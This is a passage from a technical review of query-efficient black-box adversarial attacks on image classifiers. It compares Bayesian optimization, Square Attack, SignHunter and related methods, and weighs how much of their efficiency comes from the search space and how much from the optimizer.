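The hard-label attack of Shukla and colleagues keeps this design but receives only the predicted label. It searches over 5 by 5 to 18 by 18 values per channel and maps them to the image by nearest-neighbour upsampling under the l-infinity norm, or by low-frequency sine and cosine patterns under l2. With an l-infinity limit of 0.05 and a budget of 1,000 queries, it fooled ResNet-50 on 67.5% of images, Inception v3 on 44.3% and VGG-16-BN on 78.5%. Sign-OPT, the best competing attack, reached 10.3%, 7.5% and 15.9%. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 0.1, the two attacks succeeded on 48.9% and 3.5% of images.

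The Gaussian process can't have contributed much to these results. Its objective is −1 until the classifier errs, and the attack stops at the first error, so the model is only ever fitted to values of −1. It therefore predicts −1 everywhere, and expected improvement is proportional to the model's uncertainty, σ, alone. The attacker queries the point where σ is largest, which is far from those she has tried. Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that the model's role at this stage is to avoid repeating similar queries. Since no answer changes the model's predictions, the attacker could have listed all the grids before seeing the image.

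This makes the attack close to random sampling in a small space. Its success rate on Inception v3 is near the 38.2% that Meunier and colleagues obtained under the same norm limit by sampling tiles without learning. The paper's ablations omit the obvious control, random draws from the same subspace.

Comparing the two attacks by Shukla and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much scores help the model. On Inception v3, the score-based attack succeeded on 81.6% of images within 200 queries, while the hard-label attack succeeded on 44.3% within 1,000. On VGG-16-BN, scores had no visible benefit. The hard-label attack averaged 34 queries per success there, so at most 17% of its successes can have taken more than 200. It therefore succeeded on at least 65% of images within 200 queries, compared with 63% for the score-based attack. The two papers used different samples of images and tuned their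 grids separately, so small differences mean little.

The hard-label paper does include a useful test of the search space, in which Sign-OPT searches the same kind of low-frequency subspace. These are the success rates with an l2 limit of 20 and 1,000 queries:

| | Sign-OPT, pixels | Sign-OPT, low frequencies | Bayesian, low frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 43.5% | 56.0% | 66.7% |
| Inception v3 | 22.8% | 34.8% | 39.9% |
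| VGG-16-BN | 60.6% | 70.8% | 72.0% |

The subspace accounts for 54%, 70% and 90% of the gain, in the order of the rows. With a limit of 5, it barely improves Sign-OPT on ResNet-50 or Inception v3.

Sign-OPT still needs about 900 queries per success in the subspace, while the Bayesian attack needs about 60. Shukla and colleagues credit Bayesian optimization with this difference. A simpler explanation is that Sign-OPT starts with a large perturbation that already fools the classifier and uses its queries to shrink it, while the Bayesian attack submits perturbations that already satisfy the limit.

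Their other ablations keep the optimizer fixed. On ResNet-50, the attack succeeded on 66.7% of images with low frequencies and 33.3% with random vectors. The best mapping depended on the norm. Under l2, the success rate was 66.7% with low frequencies and 59.5% with upsampled grids, but under l-infinity it was 59.2% with low frequencies and 67.5% with grids. Shukla and colleagues suggest that each mapping works best under the norm it preserves.

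Zhang and Yu (2021), in *BO-DBA*, also point out that a Gaussian process cannot model an objective that stays at −1. Their attack instead models the distance to the decision boundary along a direction. The attacker measures this distance by stepping outward until the label changes, then narrowing the interval by binary search. Each observation takes several queries but gives the model a real number to learn from. They report that the attack reaches in 200 queries a distortion that took HopSkipJump and an earlier boundary-distance attack more than 15,000. In that comparison, again, only the Bayesian attack uses a generator with few inputs.

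### A genetic algorithm on the same grids

Ru and colleagues ran a much better controlled test. They made targeted attacks under an l-infinity limit, using bilinear upsampling, and compared Bayesian optimization with ZOO, GenAttack and AutoZOOM, which estimates gradients and reduces the dimension. For the main tests, they searched 196 dimensions on MNIST and 588 on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 queries. On ImageNet, they searched 6,912 dimensions with 2,000 queries.

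They also proposed an additive Gaussian process, which splits the coordinates into groups and models the score as a sum of one function per group. A linear function is such a sum, so the assumption is reasonable wherever the loss is nearly linear.

In an appendix, GenAttack and both Gaussian processes search the same grids on 7 MNIST images and 27 CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the average number of queries, rounded to the nearest ten, with each failure counted as 1,000 queries.

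| Search space | GenAttack | Plain Gaussian process | Additive Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 14 × 14 | 260 | 190 | 90 |
| MNIST, 16 × 16 | 260 | 110 | 70 |
| MNIST, 28 × 28 (pixels) | 500 | 240 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, 8 × 8 × 3 | 520 | 520 | 430 |
| CIFAR-10, 14 × 14 × 3 | 490 | 350 | 290 |
| CIFAR-10, 16 × 16 × 3 | 480 | 410 | 330 |

On MNIST, replacing GenAttack with the additive model cuts queries by a factor of three to five on every grid. Moving from pixels to the 16 by 16 grid cuts them by a factor of 1.9 for GenAttack and 1.4 for the additive model, so the optimizer matters more than the search space on this dataset. On CIFAR-10, the additive model cuts queries by a smaller factor, 1.2 to 1.7.

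The ImageNet test also gave GenAttack the same upsampling. On 50 images, GenAttack succeeded on 12%, the plain Gaussian process on 16% and the additive one on 60%. The plain model beat GenAttack by only two images, but the additive model's lead is far too large to be due to chance. GenAttack also reached 60% eventually, after 4,711 queries instead of 1,985.

AutoZOOM is a less informative baseline because it minimises the l2 norm, while Ru and colleagues counted its successes only if they also met the l-infinity limit. GenAttack, with its population of six, may not be the strongest rival either. These tests do not include CMA-ES, which did better than simpler evolution strategies on equal grids.

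Ru and colleagues also made the attack select its grid resolution automatically. Every 40 queries, it fits a separate Gaussian process at each candidate resolution and keeps the resolution that best explains the scores so far. This raised the plain model's success rate from 72% to 87% on CIFAR-10 and from 16% to 32% on ImageNet. The best resolution varied from image to image, so part of the benefit of a small search space depends on choosing its size well.

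### Four numbers and random choice

Co and colleagues reduced the space much further. They perturbed images with Perlin noise, a texture that film and game artists use to imitate natural surfaces. Four parameters control it: two wavelengths, the number of layers of detail and the frequency of a sine function that turns the noise into sharp bands. Half of the patterns with randomly chosen parameters made Inception v3 misclassify more than 57% of images, including those it already got wrong without the noise.

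They then chose the parameters for each image in three ways, under an l-infinity limit of 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. In the last column, failures count as using the full limit.

| | Query limit | Success rate | Average, successes | Average, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perlin noise, Bayesian optimization | 100 | 91.6% | 7.0 | 15 |
| Perlin noise, Bayesian optimization | 1,000 | 92.8% | 8.4 | 80 |
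| Perlin noise, random choice | 1,000 | 91.6% | 36.3 | 117 |
| Perlin noise, L-BFGS | 1,000 | 86.5% | 70.1 | 196 |
| Bandit, tiles | 1,000 | 73.6% | 224 | 429 |

Bayesian optimization reaches the success rate of random choice with a tenth of the query limit, so it learns something useful about the harder images. The fivefold saving in average queries is harder to interpret because Co and colleagues calculated the random figure by dividing the number of patterns tried on each image by the number that worked. An image that one pattern in a thousand can fool therefore contributes a value of 1,000 to the average, while a Bayesian run can stop early or fail.

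Even so, choosing the noise at random does far better than the bandit attack. With a limit of 1,000 queries, Bayesian optimization uses 349 fewer queries than the bandit attack, and random choice uses 312 fewer, which is 89% of that reduction. L-BFGS, which searches the four parameters using estimated gradients, does worse than random choice because it gets stuck in poor local optima.

The small space also limits how often the attack can succeed. Raising the query limit from 100 to 1,000 adds only 1.2 percentage points to its success rate, while the bandit attack reaches 96.9% with 10,000.

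### Whether the small space is a requirement

Bayesian optimization needs a small search space, which justifies not running it on pixels. But random search and CMA-ES both run in the small space without difficulty, so there is no similar reason to leave them out. Without those runs, the small space remains a confounder, because its contribution to query efficiency can't be separated from the optimizer's.

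Recent work also casts doubt on the need for few dimensions. Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, changed only the prior on the length scales, making it favour longer ones as the dimension grows. With this change, standard Bayesian optimization beat specialised high-dimensional methods on several real-world tasks. *BO-Arena* (2026) describes the scaling as proportional to the square root of the dimension, the rule that keeps the correlation constant in the earlier table. It calls this arguably the simplest solution so far. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) identifies a related failure, in which the slope of the fitting criterion vanishes if the length scales start too short, so the software cannot find longer ones.

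Suwandi and Yin (2026), in *GRAPE*, tested the idea on attacks without reducing the space. Under l-infinity limits of 0.3 for MNIST and 0.2 for CIFAR-10, they measured these average query counts:

| | MNIST, 784 dimensions | CIFAR-10, 1,024 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 1,971 | 3,222 |
| Standard Bayesian optimization | 1,589 | 2,563 |
| With scaled length-scale prior | 1,381 | 2,114 |
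| GRAPE | 216 | 341 |

The scaled prior saves only 13% and 18% over the standard method. GRAPE saves far more by searching locally. It uses the Gaussian process to estimate the gradient at the current perturbation, makes a few queries to improve that estimate, and then steps in the direction with the largest expected gain. The main problem for these attacks seems to be searching the whole space at once, and better length scales only partly solve it.

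But the standard method may have been a weak baseline. Ru and colleagues used a plain Gaussian process on the same 784 MNIST pixels with the same norm limit, and averaged 225 queries per success, even though their attacks were targeted and therefore harder. The networks may differ between the two studies, but the Gaussian processes were also fitted differently. Ru and colleagues evaluated 5,000 combinations of kernel settings and refined the best five, which would help to avoid the vanishing slopes.

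The most informative test on ImageNet is in *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior* (Cheng, Miao and colleagues, 2024). It compares three optimizers, each with and without dimension reduction, on 1,000 images with a limit of 1,000 queries per image. RGF is a gradient estimator similar to NES. Each cell gives the success rate on Inception v3, then the average number of queries over all images, with failures counted as 1,000.

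| Search space | Bandit | RGF | Bayesian optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 45.8%, 680 | 54.5%, 600 | 89.2%, 260 |
| Reduced | 60.3%, 550 | 73.6%, 410 | 94.1%, 160 |

Bayesian optimization works well on all 268,203 coordinates, where it needs fewer queries than either rival does in the reduced space. Reducing the space still cuts its average query count by about 40%. Starting from RGF on pixels, either the optimizer or the search space can be changed first. Averaged over these two orders, the change of optimizer accounts for 68% of the total saving in queries on Inception v3, 72% on a vision transformer and 88% on MobileNet-v2, a compact convolutional network.

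These shares probably overstate what the Gaussian process itself contributes. The Bayesian attack starts from ten random perturbations and can jump anywhere within the norm limit, while RGF builds up its perturbation in steps. Square Attack also makes large changes from the start, and its query counts are closer to the Bayesian attack's than RGF's are. It averages about 380 queries on Inception v3 and 420 on the transformer, compared with 260 and 390 for Bayesian optimization on pixels. On MobileNet-v2, Square Attack needs fewer queries, about 115 compared with 150.

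## Random search with structured steps

Random search is about the simplest optimizer an attacker can use. It stores one perturbation and one loss value, and does not track which kinds of change tend to work. Square Attack combines random search with carefully shaped changes and needs fewer queries than attacks with much more complex optimizers. Square Attack is the hardest case to divide into search space and optimizer, because the shape of the changes could belong to either.

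### One random perturbation

Meunier and colleagues tested tiles without an optimizer. They set each tile to +ε or −ε with equal probability and queried the network once. At ε = 0.05, this fooled ImageNet networks quite often. The best number of tiles was the same for Inception v3, ResNet-50 and VGG-16-BN, and for every ε from 0.01 to 0.1. Inception v3 was the most resistant, perhaps because it applies filters of several sizes in parallel.

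Their results for diagonal CMA-ES with extreme values suggest how often "quite often" is, because that attack's first queries are random tile patterns of the same kind. With 30 tiles per side, it fooled VGG-16-BN on 99.5% of images, with a median of two queries. Two random patterns were therefore enough for about half the images, so a single one must work on roughly a quarter or more. On Inception v3 and ResNet-50, the median was 20 queries.

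### Square Attack step by step

Under the l-infinity norm, Square Attack starts with vertical stripes one pixel wide. Each stripe has a random colour, with every channel at +ε or −ε. If the striped image does not fool the classifier, the attack repeats four steps:

1. It takes the side length h of the next square from a fixed schedule.
2. It picks a random position where the square fits inside the image.
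3. It draws one random sign for each colour channel and sets the whole square to that sign times ε.
4. It queries the classifier and keeps the change if the margin loss falls. Otherwise it restores the previous perturbation.

The third step of Andriushchenko and colleagues' algorithm adds 2ε or −2ε and then clips the result to the range from −ε to +ε. Adding 2ε moves a pixel from −ε to +ε, while a pixel already at +ε goes to 3ε and is clipped back to +ε. Each square therefore replaces the existing perturbation with one of eight flat colours.

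The first squares cover 5% of the image. With a budget of 10,000 queries, their area halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 iterations. On a 224 by 224 image, the side length goes from 50 pixels to 35, 25, 18, 13, 9, 6, 4 and 3. The starting size needs little tuning. With starting squares that covered anywhere from 1.25% to 40% of the image, the attack fooled ResNet-50 on every test image and averaged fewer than 140 queries.

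### Shape, signs and starting point

Andriushchenko and colleagues varied these design choices and tested each version on 1,000 images, using ResNet-50 and ε = 0.05. Every version in the table had a failure rate of 0.0%, so survivorship bias does not distort the averages. "Scattered" means the attack changes as many pixels as a square contains but picks them at random.

| Pixels changed | Random signs | Start | Average queries | Median |
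|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Every coordinate | Random pixels | 393 | 132 |
| Scattered | Every coordinate | Vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Every coordinate | Vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Square | One for all channels | Vertical stripes | 129 | 18 |
| Rectangle | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per channel | Random pixels | 91 | 26 |
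| Square | One per channel | Random squares | 90 | 20 |
| Square | One per channel | Horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
| Square | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

Four of the rows with vertical stripes test two changes, separately and together: using squares and using one sign per channel. The average is 401 queries with neither change and 73 with both. Using squares saves 248 queries if that change is made first and 266 if it is made second, while using one sign per channel saves 62 or 80. Averaged over the two orders, squares account for 78% of the saving. Sharing a sign cuts the average by half when the pixels are next to each other and by 15% when they aren't.

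The attack in the first row has no spatial structure in its start or its steps. It needs 393 queries, while the tiled bandit attack averages 727 on this network and fails on 1.4% of images. Random search can therefore beat a gradient estimator that works on tiles, even when it searches over 150,528 separate coordinates. The restriction to extreme values, the large changes from the first query onward and the margin loss may all contribute.

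With the same random start, one-colour squares cut the average number of queries from 393 to 91, a factor of 4.3. That is about twice the typical gain from moving gradient estimators to tiles or low frequencies.

The starting perturbation matters mainly for easy images. Vertical stripes cut the median number of queries from 26 to 11, but the average only from 91 to 73. When the attack changes scattered pixels instead of squares, stripes cut the median from 132 to 48 without lowering the average. At its median of 11 queries, the complete attack has tried ten squares that each cover 5% of the image, so at least half of the image still has its original stripes.

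The stripes' success doesn't fit a purely low-frequency explanation. Their colour can change at every column, so they contain the highest horizontal frequencies, yet they work better than random squares as a starting point. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that convolutional networks are particularly sensitive to them.

Under the l2 norm, the attack picks two windows, sets the perturbation in one to zero and uses the freed length to add a pattern to the other. The pattern has two peaks of opposite sign that fade towards the edges. The starting perturbation matters less here, with averages between 616 and 696 queries for four different starts. Giving every pixel of the pattern its own random sign raises the average to 1,050 queries and the failure rate from 0.7% to 3.3%.

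### Why squares work

Andriushchenko and colleagues justify the squares by the way convolutional networks process an image. Each output of the first layer is a weighted sum of the pixels under a small filter, say s by s. The output can change by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and only if the perturbation covers every pixel under the filter. A rectangle of a by b pixels has

(a − s + 1)(b − s + 1)

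positions where the whole filter fits inside. For a 3 by 3 filter and 36 changed pixels, a 6 by 6 square has 16 such positions, a 4 by 9 rectangle has 14 and a 3 by 12 strip has 10. Scattered pixels usually have none. They prove that, for a given number of pixels, a square or something close to it always gives the most positions.

This argument explains why the pixels should be together, but not why they should have the same sign. To reach the maximum, the signs of the perturbation have to match those of the filter weights. In a square of constant value, positive and negative weights offset each other, and an edge-detecting filter whose weights add up to zero does not respond inside the square. The argument also covers only the first layer.

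The experimental support is limited too. Rectangles needed 93 queries and squares 73, but the rectangles' area also varied at random, so shape was not the only difference. Square Attack works equally well on networks with dilated filters, which skip pixels, averaging between 48 and 86 queries. In tests by Cheng, Miao and colleagues, it needed only slightly more queries on a vision transformer than on Inception v3. The benefit of squares therefore does not seem to depend on small sliding filters.

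The Square Attack paper's second argument is more convincing, and it uses the same property of gradients that makes tiles work. Suppose the gradient is 1 at every pixel of an h by h square. Changing all these pixels by 2ε in the same direction changes a linear loss by 2εh². If each pixel's sign is chosen independently at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical change is only about 2εh. For a square 50 pixels wide, a shared sign is therefore about 50 times as effective. Real gradients are much less regular, and in the ablation the shared sign only halves the number of queries.

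### Extreme values on a grid

Two other attacks also use only −ε and +ε, but they choose the values in a fixed order. Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, note that if the loss is linear, some perturbation with only extreme values is optimal, so they treat the attack as a choice of which coordinates get +ε. Their attack begins with −ε everywhere and divides the perturbation into blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, which gives 8 × 8 × 3 = 192 blocks for Inception v3.

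The attacker measures how much switching each block to +ε would raise the loss, working through the blocks in groups of 64. She switches the best block, then the next best, as long as this raises the loss. Next she switches back any block if doing so raises the loss. Finally she divides every block into four and repeats the procedure.

Remeasuring every block's gain after each switch would take too many queries. The attacker therefore keeps the old gains as upper bounds, remeasures only the block with the highest one, and switches it if it still ranks first. This always finds the best block if gains can only shrink as more blocks switch, a property called submodularity. A classifier's loss need not be submodular, so the shortcut is a heuristic, although it works well. In a two-pixel example by Moon and colleagues, switching the second pixel raises the loss by 0.57 on its own but by 1.43 after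 the first has switched.

In tests on Inception v3, the attack succeeded on 98.5% of images and averaged 722 queries, compared with 94.9% and 1,030 for the bandit attack. Its median was 237 queries. The first round of measurements alone takes 192, so at least half of the successful runs probably never split a block and searched over only 192 yes-or-no choices.

*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) introduces SignHunter, an attack that starts with a random sign for every coordinate. It flips all the signs and keeps the change if the loss rises. It then does the same with each half of the coordinates, then each quarter, each eighth and so on.

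Suppose four coordinates affect the loss equally, and the starting signs are right for the first two and wrong for the last two. Flipping all four leaves the loss unchanged, flipping the first two lowers it, and flipping the last two raises it by correcting both signs. In general, flipping a group helps if its wrong signs outweigh its right ones, with each sign weighted by the size of the loss's slope along that coordinate.

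Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly prove that a complete run is at least as effective as the fast gradient sign method, a white-box attack that moves every pixel by ε along the sign of its gradient. The proof assumes that finite differences measure the slopes accurately, and for Inception v3 it allows a complete run about a million queries. Half of the successful attacks finish within 95 queries, when the groups still contain about 4,200 coordinates, and even after 10,000 queries the groups contain about 33. The theorem therefore explains little about why the attack is fast. Their extension of the corrupted-sign test of Ilyas and colleagues is more useful. A single step with the right signs for the 30% of coordinates with the steepest slopes made networks misclassify about 70% of images on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

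SignHunter's groups usually form horizontal bands, because consecutive coordinates in an image array are mostly neighbouring pixels. Halving the list of coordinates therefore builds in some of the same spatial structure as tiles, although Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly describe the attack as using no prior knowledge of the data. Running it on shuffled coordinates would show how much this structure helps.

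### The complete attacks compared

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared Square Attack with these and other methods at ε = 0.05 with a budget of 10,000 queries. Each cell gives the failure rate, then the average and median number of queries over successful attacks.

| | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16-BN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, tiles | 3.4%, 957, 218 | 1.4%, 727, 136 | 2.0%, 394, 36 |
| Parsimonious | 1.5%, 722, 237 | – | – |
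| Full CMA-ES, tiles | 0.8%, 630, 259 | 0.0%, 270, 143 | 0.1%, 219, 107 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES, tiles, extreme values | 2.3%, 424, 20 | 1.2%, 417, 20 | 0.5%, 211, 2 |
| SignHunter | 1.0%, 471, 95 | 0.1%, 129, 39 | 0.3%, 95, 43 |
| Square Attack | 0.3%, 197, 24 | 0.0%, 73, 11 | 0.0%, 31, 1 |

Square Attack has the lowest average query count and failure rate on every network. Its median of 1 query on VGG-16-BN means that the initial stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images, before the optimizer had any feedback. Medians this low therefore mostly measure the effect of the starting point. On Inception v3, diagonal CMA-ES with extreme values has a lower median than Square Attack (20 queries compared with 24), but its average is more than twice as high.

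The comparison does not isolate the effect of the square-shaped updates, because the parsimonious and CMA-ES results come from their own papers, which used different images and cross-entropy instead of the margin loss. On Inception v3, full CMA-ES needs 3.2 times as many queries per success as Square Attack. The Cauchy (1+1)-ES, the best tile-based evolution strategy with a margin loss, averages 347 queries per success, 1.8 times as many as Square Attack.

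In targeted attacks on Inception v3, Square Attack and full CMA-ES both used cross-entropy loss and succeeded on every image. CMA-ES averaged 6,662 queries, about 1.5 times Square Attack's 4,584. Because the two methods used the same loss here and a lucky start matters less in targeted attacks, part of Square Attack's larger lead in untargeted attacks probably comes from its striped initialization and its loss.

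### Search space or proposal distribution

Under the earlier convention, a restriction is part of the search space only if it is permanent. If the squares eventually shrink to single pixels, the attack can reach every combination of −ε and +ε, so the squares are part of the proposal distribution only. This happens on CIFAR-10 images, which are only 32 pixels wide.

On 224-pixel images, the squares never get smaller than 3 by 3 pixels. The last accepted change always leaves a flat square of at least this size, so the attack cannot produce some patterns, such as a checkerboard. This restriction is slight, since flat 3 by 3 squares at every possible position span 222 × 222 × 3 = 147,852 dimensions, or 98% of the total, while tiles of the same size on a fixed grid span about a ninth. Even 50 by 50 squares span 61%, because they can start at any pixel.

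In *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*, Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021) explicitly treat the squares as a proposal distribution. They keep the striped start and the random positions but replace the size schedule with a small neural network. Its inputs are the number of queries so far and how often recent squares have lowered the margin. A second network sets the probabilities of the eight colours. They trained both networks with full access to one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, then used them to attack other classifiers without further training.

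The learned schedules improved the measured robust accuracy (the share of images still classified correctly under attack) by up to 5.6% on CIFAR-10 and up to 20% on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, compared with hand-designed schedules. Yatsura and colleagues left the search space almost unchanged, so the gain comes from the optimizer. Some of it may come from what the two networks learned from a classifier that ordinary Square Attack does not use.

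There is also a good case for treating squares as a softer form of tiles. Random tile values give pixels a correlation of 1 inside each tile and 0 between tiles. For a random square of side h, two pixels that are dx columns and dy rows apart have a correlation of

(1 − dx/h)(1 − dy/h)

if both distances are less than h, and 0 otherwise, ignoring edge effects. This is exactly the average correlation for h-pixel tiles if the whole grid shifts to a random position before each draw. The squares therefore contain the same assumption about neighbouring pixels but no fixed boundaries.

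A typical run also explores far fewer perturbations than the attack could reach. On ResNet-50, half of the runs end after the stripes and at most ten 50-pixel squares. These runs succeed within a small, coarse set of perturbations, much as a tiled attack would.

By convention, the squares count as part of the optimizer, but most of their benefit comes from knowledge about images, not from learning during the attack. A direct test would run the same random search, with the same start, loss and schedule, but confine the squares to a fixed grid. Andriushchenko and colleagues credit the free positions with making their attack more flexible and effective than earlier ones, but their ablation doesn't include this test. It shows that spatial structure improves random search by a factor of four to five, but not whether a fixed grid would provide most of that improvement.

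### Starting points when only the label is visible

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gradient Structure Estimation under Label-Only Oracles via Spectral Sensitivity* that earlier label-only attacks neglected how the search starts. Like RayS, their attack searches over patterns of plus and minus signs for a direction in which the decision boundary is close. It succeeds once the distance to the boundary is within the l-infinity limit.

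The starting pattern takes no queries to construct. The attacker divides the original image into blocks, applies the DCT to each and measures how much each frequency's weight varies between blocks. The attacker then draws random weights with the same variances, converts them back to pixels and keeps only the signs. The table gives the distance from different starting patterns to ResNet-50's decision boundary.

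| Starting direction | Average l-infinity distance | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.363 | 0.341 |
| Image from another class | 0.362 | 0.364 |
| Alternating runs of equal signs | 0.108 | 0.072 |
| Random coloured squares | 0.091 | 0.083 |
| Frequencies matched to the image | 0.078 | 0.069 |

With a typical limit of 0.05, the best start is already close to success. But simple alternating runs have almost the same median distance as the frequency-matched pattern, so most of the improvement seems to come from giving neighbouring pixels the same sign rather than from the image's statistics.

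The benefit is largest when few queries are allowed. On ResNet-50 with a limit of 0.05, the complete attack succeeded on 55.0% of images within 50 queries, compared with 22.5% for ADBA, a faster relative of RayS. Within 1,000 queries, the rates were 97.5% and 93.5%. Each test used 200 images, so the gap at 1,000 queries is only eight images.

Liu and colleagues also changed how the search groups pixels. RayS and ADBA repeatedly halve the list of coordinates, while the new search keeps runs of equal signs in the starting pattern together. They crossed the two searches with several starts on a vision transformer and an adversarially trained WideResNet-50. Their full start uses some queries to choose a block size and to compare the frequency pattern with one based on squares. These are the success rates:

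| Start | Transformer, halving | Transformer, runs | WideResNet, halving | WideResNet, runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 52.5% | 70.5% | 16.5% | 42.0% |
| All signs positive | 75.5% | 75.5% | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Full start | 77.0% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

ADBA normally starts with all signs positive. Compared with that baseline on the transformer, the new start alone raises the success rate by 1.5 percentage points. The new search alone adds nothing, because without a pattern it works just like halving. Together they add 10 points. On the WideResNet, the new start lowers the success rate by 8 points with the old search but raises it by 5.5 points with the new one. The gain over ADBA's usual start therefore comes almost entirely from combining the new start with the new search. Compared with Gaussian noise, the new start alone appears to add 24.5 points on the transformer, so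 its apparent contribution depends heavily on the baseline.

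## Studies that change both the search space and the optimizer

A few studies run several optimizers in several search spaces against the same networks. None tunes every attack for every space and compares all the combinations, but they show that the same attack can rank first in one condition and near last in another.

### Five targeted attacks on one network

Ughi and colleagues compared the parsimonious attack, Square Attack, GenAttack, a Frank-Wolfe attack, and their own attack, BOBYQA. They ran all five as targeted attacks on ResNet-50 under an l-infinity limit, with up to 3,000 queries on CIFAR-10 and 15,000 on ImageNet. They used the settings and dimension reduction that each attack's inventors recommended, so both the optimizer and the search space differ between attacks.

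BOBYQA can fit a quadratic surface, but the attack uses only a linear one,

m(x + p) = a + cᵀp,

where x is the current perturbation and p is a change to it. The attacker works through coarse-to-fine grids, from 2 by 2 blocks per colour channel upwards. For a batch of b blocks she makes b + 1 queries, one at the current perturbation and one after changing each block, which is just enough to determine a and c. She then queries the classifier at the model's lowest point nearby, drops the least informative old query and refits. After a few such steps she takes the next batch, starting with the blocks that contrast most with their neighbours.

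Ughi, Abrol and Tanner explain in *A Model-Based Derivative-Free Approach to Black-Box Adversarial Examples* (2020), their first paper on the attack, that a quadratic model did no better per batch than a linear one and needed 2b + 1 queries to set up. They used batches of 50 with about five further queries each. At that rate, 15,000 queries run out partway through the sixth grid, whose blocks are nearly 5 pixels wide on a 299-pixel image, so BOBYQA never searches individual pixels on ImageNet. Because its model is linear, it also tends to finish with extreme values.

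The table gives the success rates that the later study reports as numbers.

| Network | Limit ε | Queries | Square Attack | Parsimonious | BOBYQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.05 | 1,000 | 97% | 94% | 88% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.005 | 3,000 | 20% | about 13% | about 13% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 0.05 | 3,000 | 25% | 29% | 23% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 0.1 | 15,000 | 7% | 33% | 24% |

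On the ordinary ImageNet network, Square Attack's success rate was on average 4.5 percentage points higher than the parsimonious attack's. It lost this lead at the smallest perturbations, where BOBYQA succeeded 1.42 times as often as Square Attack. With adversarial training, Square Attack fell from first place to a distant third. Each ImageNet network was attacked only 160 or 200 times per limit, so chance could explain part of the gap between 33% and 24%, but not the gap between either rate and 7%.

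Ughi and colleagues conclude that attacks restricted to extreme values generally work better. That can't explain the last row, because Square Attack and the parsimonious attack both have this restriction and change blocks of pixels. They differ in the starting pattern, the choice of the next block and the schedule. The schedule is a plausible cause, though Ughi and colleagues did not vary it. Square Attack shrinks its squares at fixed times even if the current size is still working, and Yatsura and colleagues improved the attack by changing this.

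### Did the weaker attacks use scattered pixels?

GenAttack and the Frank-Wolfe attack did worst on ImageNet. Ughi and colleagues describe both as using a variation of random lifting, with scattered pixels instead of the blocks that the three better attacks use. If this description were right, the study would be evidence that grouping neighbouring pixels matters.

For ImageNet, Alzantot and colleagues' GenAttack enlarges a small grid of noise by bilinear resizing, so each value changes several neighbouring pixels and the perturbations are smooth. They give the reduced size as 96, presumably values per side, which would reduce the number of dimensions from 268,203 to 27,648.

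The Frank-Wolfe attack, which Chen, Zhou and colleagues introduced in *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks* (2018), does not group pixels at all. It estimates the gradient from random directions in the full pixel space, much as NES does, and averages the estimate with earlier ones. If m is this running average for the targeted loss, each step under the l-infinity norm is

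x ← x − γε sign(m) − γ(x − x₀),

where x₀ is the original image and γ is the step size. The last term pulls the image back towards the original, so the attack needs no separate projection onto the norm limit.

The ImageNet comparison is between searches over pixels, a fixed smooth grid and coarse-to-fine blocks, each with a different optimizer. The Frank-Wolfe attack was competitive on CIFAR-10 at very small limits, but on ordinary ImageNet at ε = 0.05, Square Attack succeeded 1.66 times as often. This fits the view that pixel searches do worse on large images.

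GenAttack's low rank may owe more to the budget. Alzantot and colleagues allowed a million queries on ImageNet, and their median on Inception v3 was 11,081, so a limit of 15,000 would have stopped many of their successful runs. Their own ablation is more informative about the search space:

| Median queries over successes | Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 2,611,456 | 3,584,623 |
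| GenAttack on pixels, fixed settings | 97,493 | 163,995 |
| GenAttack with small grid and adaptive mutation | 11,081 | 21,966 |

Even without the small grid, GenAttack needs 27 times fewer queries than ZOO on the ordinary network. Adding the grid and the mutation schedule reduces queries by a further factor of 8.8. Measured as a ratio, most of the 237-fold saving therefore came before GenAttack changed its search space. The factor of 27 is uncertain because ZOO succeeded on only 18 of the 100 images. Alzantot and colleagues added the grid and the schedule at the same time, so we don't know how much of the 8.8 comes from the grid.

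Ughi and colleagues ran the comparison that would settle whether grouping neighbouring pixels helps. In preliminary tests, they tried BOBYQA with blocks, linear interpolation and random groups. Their first paper reports only that the alternatives were not appreciably better than blocks. It gives no figures, so blocks may have been much better or only slightly better. Both of their papers also cite Guo and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues as support for high-frequency perturbations, although those two papers argued for low-frequency ones.

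The test with 1,000 changeable pixels removed the blocks. Square Attack used single-pixel squares, the parsimonious attack started on its finest grid, and BOBYQA worked on single values. Ughi and colleagues chose the pixels separately in each colour channel, so the 1,000 are probably coordinates, about a third of those in a CIFAR-10 image. With large perturbation limits, Square Attack and the parsimonious attack performed almost identically. At ε = 0.05 the parsimonious attack did better, and at smaller limits BOBYQA beat both, probably because a linear model is more accurate over short distances. Without its squares, Square Attack lost the lead it had on ordinary CIFAR-10. This suggests that the squares produced that lead, but the test also fixed which coordinates could change, and it did not include a run with single-pixel steps over the whole image.

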